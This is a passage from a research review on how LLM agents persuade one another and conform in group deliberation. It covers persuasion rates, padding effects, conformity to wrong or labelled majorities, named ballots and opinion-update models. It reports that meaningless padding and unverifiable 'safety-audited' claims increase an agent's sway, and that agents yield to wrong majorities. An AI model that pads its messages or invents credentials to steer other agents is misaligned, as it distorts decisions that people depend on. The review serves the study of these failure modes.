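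| Qwen 72B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | |

Every speaker persuaded Gemma, while hardly any persuaded GPT-OSS except its own copy. The averages varied more among listeners (0.28 to 0.89) than among speakers (0.39 to 0.67). Across all three tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for listeners and 0.10 for speakers.

The speaker's model still matters in some pairs. Qwen strongly influenced Llama (0.53), but Llama had little influence on Qwen (0.13). Gemma was both persuasive and easy to persuade.

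GPT-OSS was far more open to its copy than to other models. The texts could explain part of that gap, because a model can disagree with its copy only on texts that it labels inconsistently. But on texts that both models labeled inconsistently, GPT-OSS still scored 0.67 with its copy and 0.14 to 0.21 with the others. Llama 70B showed the opposite pattern on such texts, scoring 0.51 with its copy and 0.59 to 0.72 with the others.

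*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model. When Claude Opus argued against a verdict, it changed the verdicts of copies of itself more often than those of other models, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions. Testing a model with copies of itself can therefore give the wrong idea of how it will behave in a mixed group.

### Size and certainty are poor guides

On sarcasm, GPT-OSS, the smallest of the four models in the table, was the most persuasive and the hardest to persuade. Llama 8B influenced Llama 70B slightly more than the reverse (0.47 versus 0.41), but Qwen 72B influenced Qwen 7B much more than the reverse (0.49 versus 0.16). Larger models were more persuasive on average, but mostly because they often persuaded copies of themselves.

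Models that were more certain, as measured by how consistently they answered alone, tended to be easier to persuade. Across the four models and three tasks, the rank correlation between consistency and susceptibility was 0.61. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest to persuade. GPT-OSS, which was consistent on only 42% of them, was the hardest. The correlation rests on only twelve data points, and GPT-OSS may account for much of it.

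A model's consistency may also be a poor measure of what it knows. Gemma always gave one particular label to 92% of the sarcasm texts, although the correct labels were split about evenly between the two options. It seems to have had a strong default label but could easily abandon it.

### Why some models hold their position

Laustsen and colleagues reran the sarcasm task with Qwen 72B and Llama 70B after removing the listener's own earlier answer from the prompt. Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76 and Qwen's backfiring nearly disappeared, while Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53. The self-anchoring that Jang and colleagues found can therefore be very strong in one model and almost absent in another.

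In another test, the researchers kept the labels but removed both models' explanations. Llama's influence on Qwen rose to 0.53, so Qwen's own explanations seem to have accounted for much of its resistance. Qwen's influence on Llama fell slightly, to 0.45.

The researchers also swapped the label and explanation of GPT-OSS with those of Llama, so that each model saw its own answer presented as the other's. Both models still gave GPT-OSS's answer more weight than Llama's answer in the same position. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama's averaged 7. The longer explanations contained more reasoning, but their length alone may also have made them more persuasive.

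### Visible reasoning, length and repetition

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Reasoning or Rambling?* by studying reasoning models, which write out a "thinking" text before they answer. A system can include this text in the message to another agent or leave it out. Three of the seven models could also answer with thinking switched off.

Speakers argued for a wrong option on exam questions that the listener had answered correctly. On 1,000 contestable claims, they tried to move the listener one step on a scale of support, neutral and oppose. Listeners were easier to persuade on the claims than on the exam questions.

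On the exam questions, including the speaker's thinking text in its message to the listener raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 percentage points. Turning thinking on without showing the text changed the rate by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The gain thus came from the listener reading the thinking text, and thinking first didn't reliably make a speaker more persuasive.

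Thinking helped listeners more consistently, lowering the success of wrong arguments by 3.4 points when speakers left out their thinking text and by 10.4 points when they included it.

Zhao and colleagues tested what made the visible text persuasive by replacing it with other material. Hunyuan was the speaker and Qwen2.5-7B was the listener.

| Included with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
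| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's thinking text | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random words and fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking text on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding was almost as effective as reasoning, and its effect grew from 47.0% with 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to 67.8% with 1,000. Content still mattered, since Gemini's text made the argument less persuasive than no text, perhaps because it conflicted with Hunyuan's argument.

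These replacement tests used a single small listener that doesn't reason before answering. The prompt also left out the listener's own earlier answer, an omission that made Qwen 72B much easier to persuade in the other study. Stronger models may not be swayed by random words. But in a deliberation among different models, a wordy one might gain more influence than its arguments justify. Giving all agents the same word limit is a sensible precaution.

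### Passing an argument along a chain

Zhao and colleagues also tested chains in which one agent tried to persuade a second, which then argued to a third for whatever answer it had reached. On exam questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan 54.2% of the time directly but only 19.6% of the time through Llama-3-8B. On the contestable claims, one chain succeeded slightly more often than direct persuasion, 65.5% of the time versus 63.9%.

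They then tested longer chains that all began with Llama-3-8B and ended with DeepSeek-R1.

| Chain | Persuasion rate on claims | Persuasion rate on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One agent in between | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two agents in between | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| The same two in reverse order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Three agents in between | 21.2% | 5.7% |

The persuasion rate for a direct conversation between the first and last agents doesn't predict the result of a chain, but this doesn't mean that restating an argument makes it stronger. In the longer chains, a different model delivers the final message, and that model may be better than Llama at persuading DeepSeek-R1. A fairer baseline would be that model's success rate when it argues with DeepSeek-R1 directly.

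These results also leave open whether a chain's success can be predicted from its separate links. If agent A persuades B half the time, and B then persuades C half the time, A's argument should persuade C in about a quarter of cases. Zhao and colleagues compared chains with direct persuasion and did not test this kind of estimate.

### When the persuader's strength matters

A stronger persuader may have little advantage over a listener with no opinion to defend. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, using 13 AI assistants and topics such as abortion and privatization, in Brazilian Portuguese. A language model played a user who argued for one side over five turns, and another model judged which side the assistant's last reply supported.

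The researchers first identified each assistant's position from a conversation with a user who took no side. They then had three models of different strength play a user who tried to persuade the assistant. The weakest was Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model.

| Model playing the user | Persuaded assistants with no opinion | Persuaded assistants with the opposite opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
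| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |

The gap between the strongest and weakest persuader was 6.3 points when the assistant had no opinion and 12.4 points when it had one. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the quality of an argument matters mainly when it has to change an existing view. This is plausible, but each user model had only 110 conversations in the first test and about 200 in the second. If the conversations are treated as independent, the margins of error are roughly ten and nine points. The second gap is probably real, but the data don't clearly show that it is larger than the first.

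Some of these changes would also have happened by chance. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the verdict matched in only 79.1% of cases. An assistant counted as having an opinion might therefore have seemed neutral in another run.

The listener again made a larger difference than the persuader. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking abandoned their opinions in only 6 to 27% of conversations, whichever model argued with them. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned its opinion in 100% of conversations with Opus and 83% with Haiku. Developers train assistants to be helpful to users, so these models might yield less to another agent than to a user.

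A model can resist persuasion without judging arguments well. In debates on 21% of the topics, Haiku opposed the user whichever side the user took.

### Training a model to resist and accept

Ideally, an agent would keep its right answers and give up its wrong ones. Suppose that it is right on a share *a* of questions, keeps a right answer under challenge with probability *k*, and corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. Its accuracy after the challenge is then

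*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

An agent that resists every challenge keeps all its right answers (*k* = 1) and corrects none of its errors (*c* = 0), so its accuracy stays at *a* even when its peer is correct. An agent that accepts every challenge corrects all its errors if the peer is right, but loses all its right answers if the peer is wrong. If an agent is right 70% of the time, keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its errors, its accuracy would rise to 74%.

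Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, developed an early training method for this problem:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the speaking model writes several alternative replies, some more accepting or resistant than others, which creates a tree of possible conversations.
2. Each reply scores a point if its answer is correct, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it.
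3. The researchers pair replies to the same message that give different answers, and train a model to prefer the one with the higher score.
4. They balance the training examples between resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

They compared this with training on only one kind of example. The table shows the share of correct answers after a peer argued for a wrong or a right answer.

| Training | Llama 8B, peer wrong | Llama 8B, peer right | Llama 70B, peer wrong | Llama 70B, peer right |
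|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training made both models reject most corrections. It didn't even help the 70B model against wrong peers, probably because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer. Balanced training gave the best overall accuracy in both models.

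Balanced training also made the accuracy of mixed teams depend less on speaking order. When an untrained 70B model discussed trivia with an untrained 8B model, they averaged about 75% accuracy if the smaller model went first and 69% if the larger one did. After the 70B model received balanced training, the figures were 75% and 73%. Xu and colleagues found that the stronger agent had more influence when it spoke first. In these trivia discussions, however, both models had already answered separately, so the one that opened the discussion was also the first to read its partner's answer.

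### Later attempts

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the approach to longer conversations and safety questions. They gave each model three persuasive messages in a row, arguing for a wrong answer if its first answer was right and for the right answer if its first answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly every argument. On knowledge questions, it corrected 98.7% of its errors but also abandoned 96.7% of its right answers. GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its right answers.

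Their training method, Holistic DPO, rewards correct first answers, resistance to misleading messages and acceptance of corrections. With this training, Llama's accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. Tan and colleagues report that the method also made the model more receptive to corrections, unlike a cautionary prompt or training only for resistance. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) applies a related idea to reasoning models, training them for multi-agent debate so that they compare solutions and correct their errors.

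More recent work suggests that the balance is hard to achieve in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that reducing a model's tendency to give in to unsupported pressure often makes it less responsive to real evidence, even when training targets both. The two behaviors rely on overlapping parts of the network. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models that more often adopt a user's position also tend to adopt positions endorsed by a reliable source.

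The length of the reply may explain part of this link. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer when a model can't finish its reasoning. When the model has enough room to finish, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. This could affect the earlier comparisons, because listeners in the Laustsen study gave their final label without an explanation, and Zhao asked models for a single letter.

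All these training methods need an answer key, which contested questions lack. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that whether their trained 8B model switched answers depended mostly on the relative probabilities it assigned to the two answers. The more probable answer is often correct on trivia, but on a contested question, relying on these probabilities could move every agent toward the model's default answer, whatever the agent's persona.

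## How majorities and public voting produce conformity

When all the other agents in a group give the same answer, an agent may adopt it for two reasons. In informational conformity, it treats the others' answers as evidence about which answer is right. In normative conformity, it agrees because the others will see its answer. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction for people in 1955. Someone who conforms for informational reasons should also give the group's answer in private, while someone who conforms for normative reasons may return to their own answer once nobody is watching.

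Researchers can only observe which changes to a prompt, such as what the peers know or who will see the vote, alter a language model's answer. Calling a model's conformity "normative" therefore doesn't imply that the model wants approval.

### Asch's experiment with people

In his 1951 experiment, Asch asked groups of eight students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. One person in each group was a real participant and the rest were actors. On 12 of 18 trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, but about three quarters of those who heard the actors conformed at least once. Still, participants conformed on only 32% of those trials overall, so most of their answers were independent, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) points out.

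The conformity rate varies between studies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average of 25% across 44 close replications. Their own replication at the University of Bern gave 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. On political questions, the rate was 38%.

Asch's result probably reflects both kinds of conformity. Some participants said afterward that they had doubted their own eyes, while others had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. Conformity also fell when participants wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud.

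### Seven wrong answers in a prompt

*LLMs Trust Their Own* gave a similar test to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a new conversation, after a list in which seven "previous participants" all gave the same wrong letter without reasons. The participants were only lines of text, so every model faced the same majority.

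The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's line test that used rows of equals signs as the lines. The conformity rate averaged 13.3%, less than half of Asch's figure. Llama 3.2 3B conformed 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. When the researchers asked models to explain their reasoning before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

Models generally conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest. On the line task, five of the 12 models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, exceeded Asch's 32% conformity rate. On the other eight tasks, only nine of the 96 combinations of model and task did, including the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, on a set of difficult exam questions.

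Some of the conformity on hard tasks may be sensible, because a model's correct first answer can be a lucky guess. The smallest models chose the right line about 48% of the time. If they pick one of the three lines at random when they can't tell, they recognize the right line in 22% of cases and guess it in another 26%. More than half of their correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and they would have little reason to keep them when seven others disagree.

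### One ally is rarely enough

Asch also had one actor give the correct answer, which reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. On average, the same change had almost no effect on the models (13.3% versus 14.1%). The table shows the conformity rate, averaged over eight tasks, as more of the seven peers gave the correct answer.

| Model size | No allies | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
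|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7–14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27–72 billion | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Conformity in small and medium models falls by almost half when the number of allies rises from two to three, even though the wrong answer still leads by four to three. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that these models abandon the wrong answer only once it is outnumbered. The models may instead be responding to the size of the lead.

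This is some evidence for informational conformity. An ally can make it easier for a person to disagree with a group. But if a model only counts answers, six against one is still strong support for the wrong answer.

### Labels on a majority

Labeling the peers changed how much their answers influenced the model, as persona labels did in one-to-one exchanges. In one test, the researchers told the model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and that the seven peers were all in either Group Blue or Group Green. In other tests, they labeled the peers as either AI assistants or humans, or as either members of the model's own family or GPT models.

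| Labels | Majority from the model's group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%. Meaningless color labels produced the largest gap. A human majority had about the same influence as an unlabeled one, perhaps because models treat unlabeled study participants as human. In a comparable 1990 experiment with people, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another group.

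The researchers also labeled peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", or as lacking that credential. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, it conformed to 19.6% of majorities with the credential and 6.2% of those without it. An agent could gain influence by claiming a credential, since the model can't check it.

Conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when one peer from the other group gave the right answer. The highest rate, 35.8%, occurred when the model and the wrong majority both had a safety credential and the correct peer didn't. The labels made the right answer look like an outsider's view. Reasoning before answering reduced the average gap in conformity between own-group and other-group majorities from 9.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

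### Newer models and plausible answers

None of these 12 models is recent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in a missing word 100 times in sentences such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless".

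Each model then chose between two candidate words and two fillers, first alone and again after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen the candidate it picked less often. When both candidates were words the model often wrote itself, seeing ten participants agree made it choose its less preferred candidate 49 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

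The effect shrank when the group chose a word that the model had never written in that sentence. It was 30 points if the word meant nearly the same as the model's favorite, 24 if the meaning partly overlapped, and zero if the meaning was very different. Most of the influence came from the first few participants, and increasing their number from five to ten changed the averages by less than three points.

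Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call agreement "informational" when the model already favors the word, and consider it closer to "normative" when the model never wrote the word. But a near-synonym the model never wrote also completes the sentence well, so the model may be accepting a reasonable suggestion. In their results, even the newest models conform readily when the group's answer is defensible. Deliberations about policy or ethics are full of defensible positions, so low conformity on exam questions may be weak evidence of how models behave in these deliberations.

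### Named and secret ballots

A cleaner test for normative conformity keeps the peers' answers the same and changes only who will see the vote. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses this test with a question that has no correct answer. Twenty participants vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gives the agent a private preference, say for the apple, and reports that several others prefer the banana. One sentence then states either that the ballot is secret or that everyone will see the agent's name and vote.

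Conformity was higher with the named ballot in four of the six models. Bito and colleagues also compared other pairs of sentences:

| Condition that the researchers added | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| Everyone will see the vote | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The agent will keep working with these peers | 4 of 6 |
| The peers have seen the room and noted its color and lighting | 5 of 6 |

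The last condition tests informational conformity, because the peers know something relevant that the agent doesn't. The effects differed by model. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote affected its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the four conditions, while Llama 3.1 70B already followed its peers in every named vote.

Making votes public adds no evidence about apples and bananas, so informational conformity can't easily explain why named and secret votes differ. However, the sentence about visibility may give the model a cue about how a person in this story would act. Agreeing on fruit to please colleagues is also ordinary courtesy, so the result may not carry over to higher-stakes questions.

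The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Bito and colleagues repeated each vote 120 times, but the repetitions add little because five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, which leaves little randomness in their answers. The comparison depends mostly on a few wordings of one question.

### Endorsed speakers and green shirts

The researchers could also direct conformity towards a particular speaker. They gave the agent a record of two earlier meetings in which a participant called agent_57 proposed something, several others agreed, and the proposal won the vote. When agent_57 then expressed a preference about the fruit, four of the six models followed it more often than they followed a speaker who wasn't in the record.

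This may not be deference to status, because someone whose proposals won by 15 votes to 4 and 16 to 3 probably has a good sense of what the group likes, which is useful to know before a vote.

Shirt color gives no such information. In another version, agent_57 had worn a green shirt, and the speaker was a new participant wearing green or yellow. Of the six models, three conformed more often to the speaker in green, one conformed more often to the speaker in yellow, and two never conformed. These mixed results are weak evidence that influence spreads through irrelevant attributes.

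### Comparing the two kinds inside a model

Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference between informational and normative conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model wrote its vote. For each layer, they calculated

difference = activations with the condition − activations without it

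They did this once for named versus secret ballots and once for peers who had or hadn't seen the room. They then measured the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is negative when the differences point in roughly opposite directions.

The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of conformity differently at first, then uses the same process to produce an answer in both cases.

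The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, because the two conditions use different sentences, one about ballots and one about wall color, in different parts of the prompt. Their early activations would probably differ even if neither sentence affected the vote. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing the differences with those from irrelevant sentences, or by adding the "named ballot" difference to the activations in a secret vote and checking whether conformity rises. Bito and colleagues describe their analysis as unfinished.

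### Private opposition and public agreement

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied whether a group of agents can publicly support a rule that most of them oppose. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance when each person wrongly believes the others agree with the rule. In one of the 100 scenarios, a homeowners' association wants to phase out gas-powered leaf blowers. Sixteen of the 20 agents are told to oppose the plan, for example because of its cost, and the other four support it.

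Each agent first gives its true opinion privately, with no discussion in its prompt. Two rounds of discussion follow, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. YS counts an opponent as conforming if its public statements are supportive or neutral.

The instructions also told opponents of the plan that others seemed to favor it and that they should try to fit in. YS therefore repeated the experiment without these two lines.

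| Model | Conforming, full instructions | Conforming, both lines removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% |

Much of Llama 3.3 70B's conformity came from the instructions, while Kimi-K2.7 conformed almost as often without them. These rates don't show how many agents endorsed the rule, because the scorer would count an opponent as conforming if it asked a question or mentioned both sides without using any of the scorer's keywords.

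The scenarios had five levels of authority, from a few people casually mentioning a norm to an order from the top. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88%, and was highest at the weakest level. YS concludes that agents respond to the presence of a norm rather than the authority behind it. However, the prompt that generated most scenarios required dissent to have negative social consequences at every level, so the levels may have differed less than their labels suggest.

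A dissenter seldom changed the discussion. When YS had someone express "serious concerns" and ask whether anyone else felt the same way, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's scenarios, but in at most 26% for any other model. GPT-4o's figure rose to 64% when agents were told that several people privately shared the concerns, but fell to 25% when they were told of a poll that accurately showed 80% opposed the rule.

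### What a private answer means for an agent

The agents in these discussions have no jobs or friends to lose. Their private and public answers come from the same model with different prompts, and neither is necessarily the agent's real view. To answer YS's private question, the agent mostly has to repeat the opinion in its instructions. In public, the conversation, and sometimes a request to fit in, can also pull its answer away from that opinion. The model may also have learned from human writing that people speak more cautiously in front of others.

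YS asked for the agents' own opinions only before the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that stopped objecting had accepted the others' arguments or was keeping its opinion to itself. To find out, the researchers would have to ask again in private afterward.

Agents can also misjudge what others privately think. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, gave groups of four agents 480 decisions, each with a correct answer. In one, a bank officer must approve, block or further review a suspicious transfer of $5 million. The agents decided alone, then again after reading vague comments that hinted at a wrong decision. In other conditions, they saw neutral comments, explicit recommendations from peers, or the decisions the other agents had made alone. The table shows how often the agents were right.

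| Model | Alone | Vague comments | Explicit recommendations | Neutral comments | Others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 61% | 66% | 75% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 58% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 42% | 49% | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 29% | 26% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 60% | 35% | 57% | 56% |

In four of these five models, showing agents the others' private decisions restored accuracy. Agents that had read the vague comments misjudged the majority's private decision in 56 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. But the researchers had written the comments to suggest the wrong decision, so it was natural for agents to read them that way. Sheshanarayana and colleagues note that the private decisions also gave agents new evidence about the task, so the recovery may not come only from correcting their beliefs about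 the group.

An agent's private answer can also change while the agent stays silent or disagrees in public. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that when some agents kept repeating a false claim, others often gave the false answer privately without endorsing it in the discussion. Most of these agents kept the false answer when the researchers asked for their own view.

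### When following a majority is reasonable

An agent that never followed a majority would waste good evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and an agent is confident in its own with probability *p*. Then *n* peers, each of whom is right with probability *q*, all choose the other answer. If they judged independently, the odds that the agent is right become

*p* / (1 − *p*) × ((1 − *q*) / *q*)ⁿ

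With seven peers who are each right 60% of the time, the second factor is about 1/17, so the agent should keep its answer only if it was more than 94% confident. But if all seven are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer, and the agent needs to be only 60% confident. Copies of a model usually fall between these extremes, as Batra and colleagues' estimate of independent voters showed.

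A conformity rate alone therefore doesn't show how often agents were wrong to yield. Asch's 32% and the 13.3% for language models can be roughly compared, because both measure how often subjects adopted a unanimous wrong answer. But the 49-point shift among newer models concerns a choice between two acceptable words, and YS's 80 to 88% includes neutral statements.

On a contested question, a majority shows what the group prefers but not necessarily which position is right. Yielding to the majority can still be reasonable if the group needs a decision that most members can accept, as in the fruit example. Yielding makes less sense for an agent assigned to represent one viewpoint, such as the disability-rights advocate on Zohny's triage panel, because users include that agent to hear an objection that others might not raise.

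## Mathematical models of how agents update their opinions

To predict agents' opinions after many rounds, researchers use update rules, which are equations that calculate each agent's next opinion from the current opinions in the group. A conformity rate describes how often agents yield to their peers, but it doesn't predict these later opinions. Statisticians and sociologists developed the best-known update rules to describe people, long before language models existed. By fitting these rules to recorded discussions among agents, researchers try to estimate how strongly peers influence an agent's opinion and how strongly other factors do.

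### Three update rules

Let x_i(k) be agent i's opinion after round k, for example the probability it gives to a diagnosis. In the rule that Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each agent moves part of the way toward the agents whose messages it reads:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + a · Σ_j (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

The sum runs over those agents, and *a* sets the step size. With *a* = 0.3, an agent that reads one neighbor closes 30% of the gap between them each round. If every agent reads every other, directly or through other agents, the group ends in full agreement.

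People often keep disagreeing however long they talk. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen accounted for this by also pulling each agent back toward its first opinion:

x_i(k+1) = s · (result of the DeGroot step) + (1 − s) · x_i(0)

Here *s* is the agent's susceptibility, between 0 and 1. When *s* is 1, the rule is the same as DeGroot's, and when it is 0, the agent keeps its initial opinion.

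Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, replaced the first opinion with an anchor, a fixed point that the agent may never have stated:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − a · Σ_j (x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − b · (x_i(k) − anchor_i)

The middle term is the DeGroot step again. The last term pulls the agent toward its anchor with strength *b*, whatever its neighbors write. The model reduces to DeGroot's rule when *b* = 0, and to Friedkin and Johnsen's when the anchor is the agent's first opinion. Researchers can't observe the anchor directly, so they have to infer it from how opinions change.

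### Why averaging stays within the starting range

For an agent with one neighbor, the DeGroot step is a weighted average:

x_i(k+1) = (1 − a) · x_i(k) + a · x_j(k)

The weights add up to 1, and neither is negative as long as *a* is between 0 and 1. With *n* neighbors, *a* can be at most 1/*n*. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it or fall below the smallest, so each round's opinions stay within the range of the previous round's, and therefore within the range of the starting opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule then averages the result with x_i(0), which also lies in that range, so the same limit applies.

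The anchor rule gives a weighted average too, but one of its ingredients is the anchor:

x_i(k+1) = (1 − a − b) · x_i(k) + a · x_j(k) + b · anchor_i

An anchor outside the range of the agents' starting opinions can therefore pull the group out of that range. Neither of the older rules can describe agents that start between 0.3 and 0.5 and all end at 0.7.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rules. Three agents in a ring start at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Each reads only the agent before it, so the first reads the third. Both *a* and *b* are 0.3, all anchors are 0.8, and susceptibility in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule is 0.8.

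| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
| DeGroot | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.40 | All at 0.40 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38, 0.39 and 0.44 |
| Hidden anchor | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 | All at 0.80 |
| Hidden anchor, no peers (a = 0) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 | All at 0.80 |

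For agent 1, the DeGroot step gives 0.3 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.36. The anchor adds 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15, for a total of 0.51.

The group's average rises from 0.40 to 0.52 whether or not the agents read each other. In a ring, each agent reads one other and has one reader, so the pulls between agents cancel out in the average. Peers can shift the average in other networks, for example when one agent has many more readers than the rest. So we can't tell from a rising average whether peers caused it.

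The spread of opinions is more informative, but only with a comparison group. Both groups start 0.20 apart. After one step, the agents with peers are 0.07 apart and those without are 0.14 apart, so reading each other did bring agents closer. But the agents without peers also converged, and a researcher who saw only their opinions before and after could easily mistake this for persuasion.

### Hidden anchors in medical diagnosis

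Pokharel and Dantu tested the rules on 90 discussions of medical cases. In each discussion, three copies of one model read a list of symptoms, and each named the five most likely of 42 diseases, with a probability for each. In each of five more rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and that of the agent before it in a ring, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times on each of three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

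In one Llama discussion, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's first estimate. Llama's agents went more than 0.10 beyond their starting range in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. When the threshold was 0.02, the figure was about 75% for all three models. Such small departures mean little, because each run has three first estimates and 15 later ones. If the estimates varied purely at random, the highest of the 18 would come from a later round five times out of six.

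Pokharel and Dantu then fitted each rule to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means the rule did no better than predicting the average change every time, and a negative score means it did worse than that.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the anchor rule did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
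| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

On the runs used for fitting, the anchor rule had the best average score in all three models, ranging from 0.61 to 0.86. This was expected, because it includes the other two rules as special cases and has more adjustable parameters. A large advantage carried over to new runs only in Llama. In Qwen, the anchor rule won most cases by small margins but lost the others by larger ones. In gpt-oss, its average of −0.94 comes mainly from one case that scored −9.43. Without that case, the average would be about zero, still below DeGroot's 0.14 on the remaining nine cases.

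The estimated strength of the anchor, *b*, was almost the same in all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36, but the anchor's location differed. Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 outside the starting range, while those of the other two models lay about 0.10 outside. When the anchor is close to an agent's first opinion, the anchor rule predicts nearly the same thing as Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, and its extra flexibility mostly fits noise.

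The evidence for Llama also has gaps. For 46% of its agents, the margin of error on *b* included zero. The paper also reports a score of 0.81 for Llama's COVID case in the comparison of rules, but −0.12 in a separate test that simulated each run forward from its first round. Errors can build up over the rounds in the second test, which may explain the difference.

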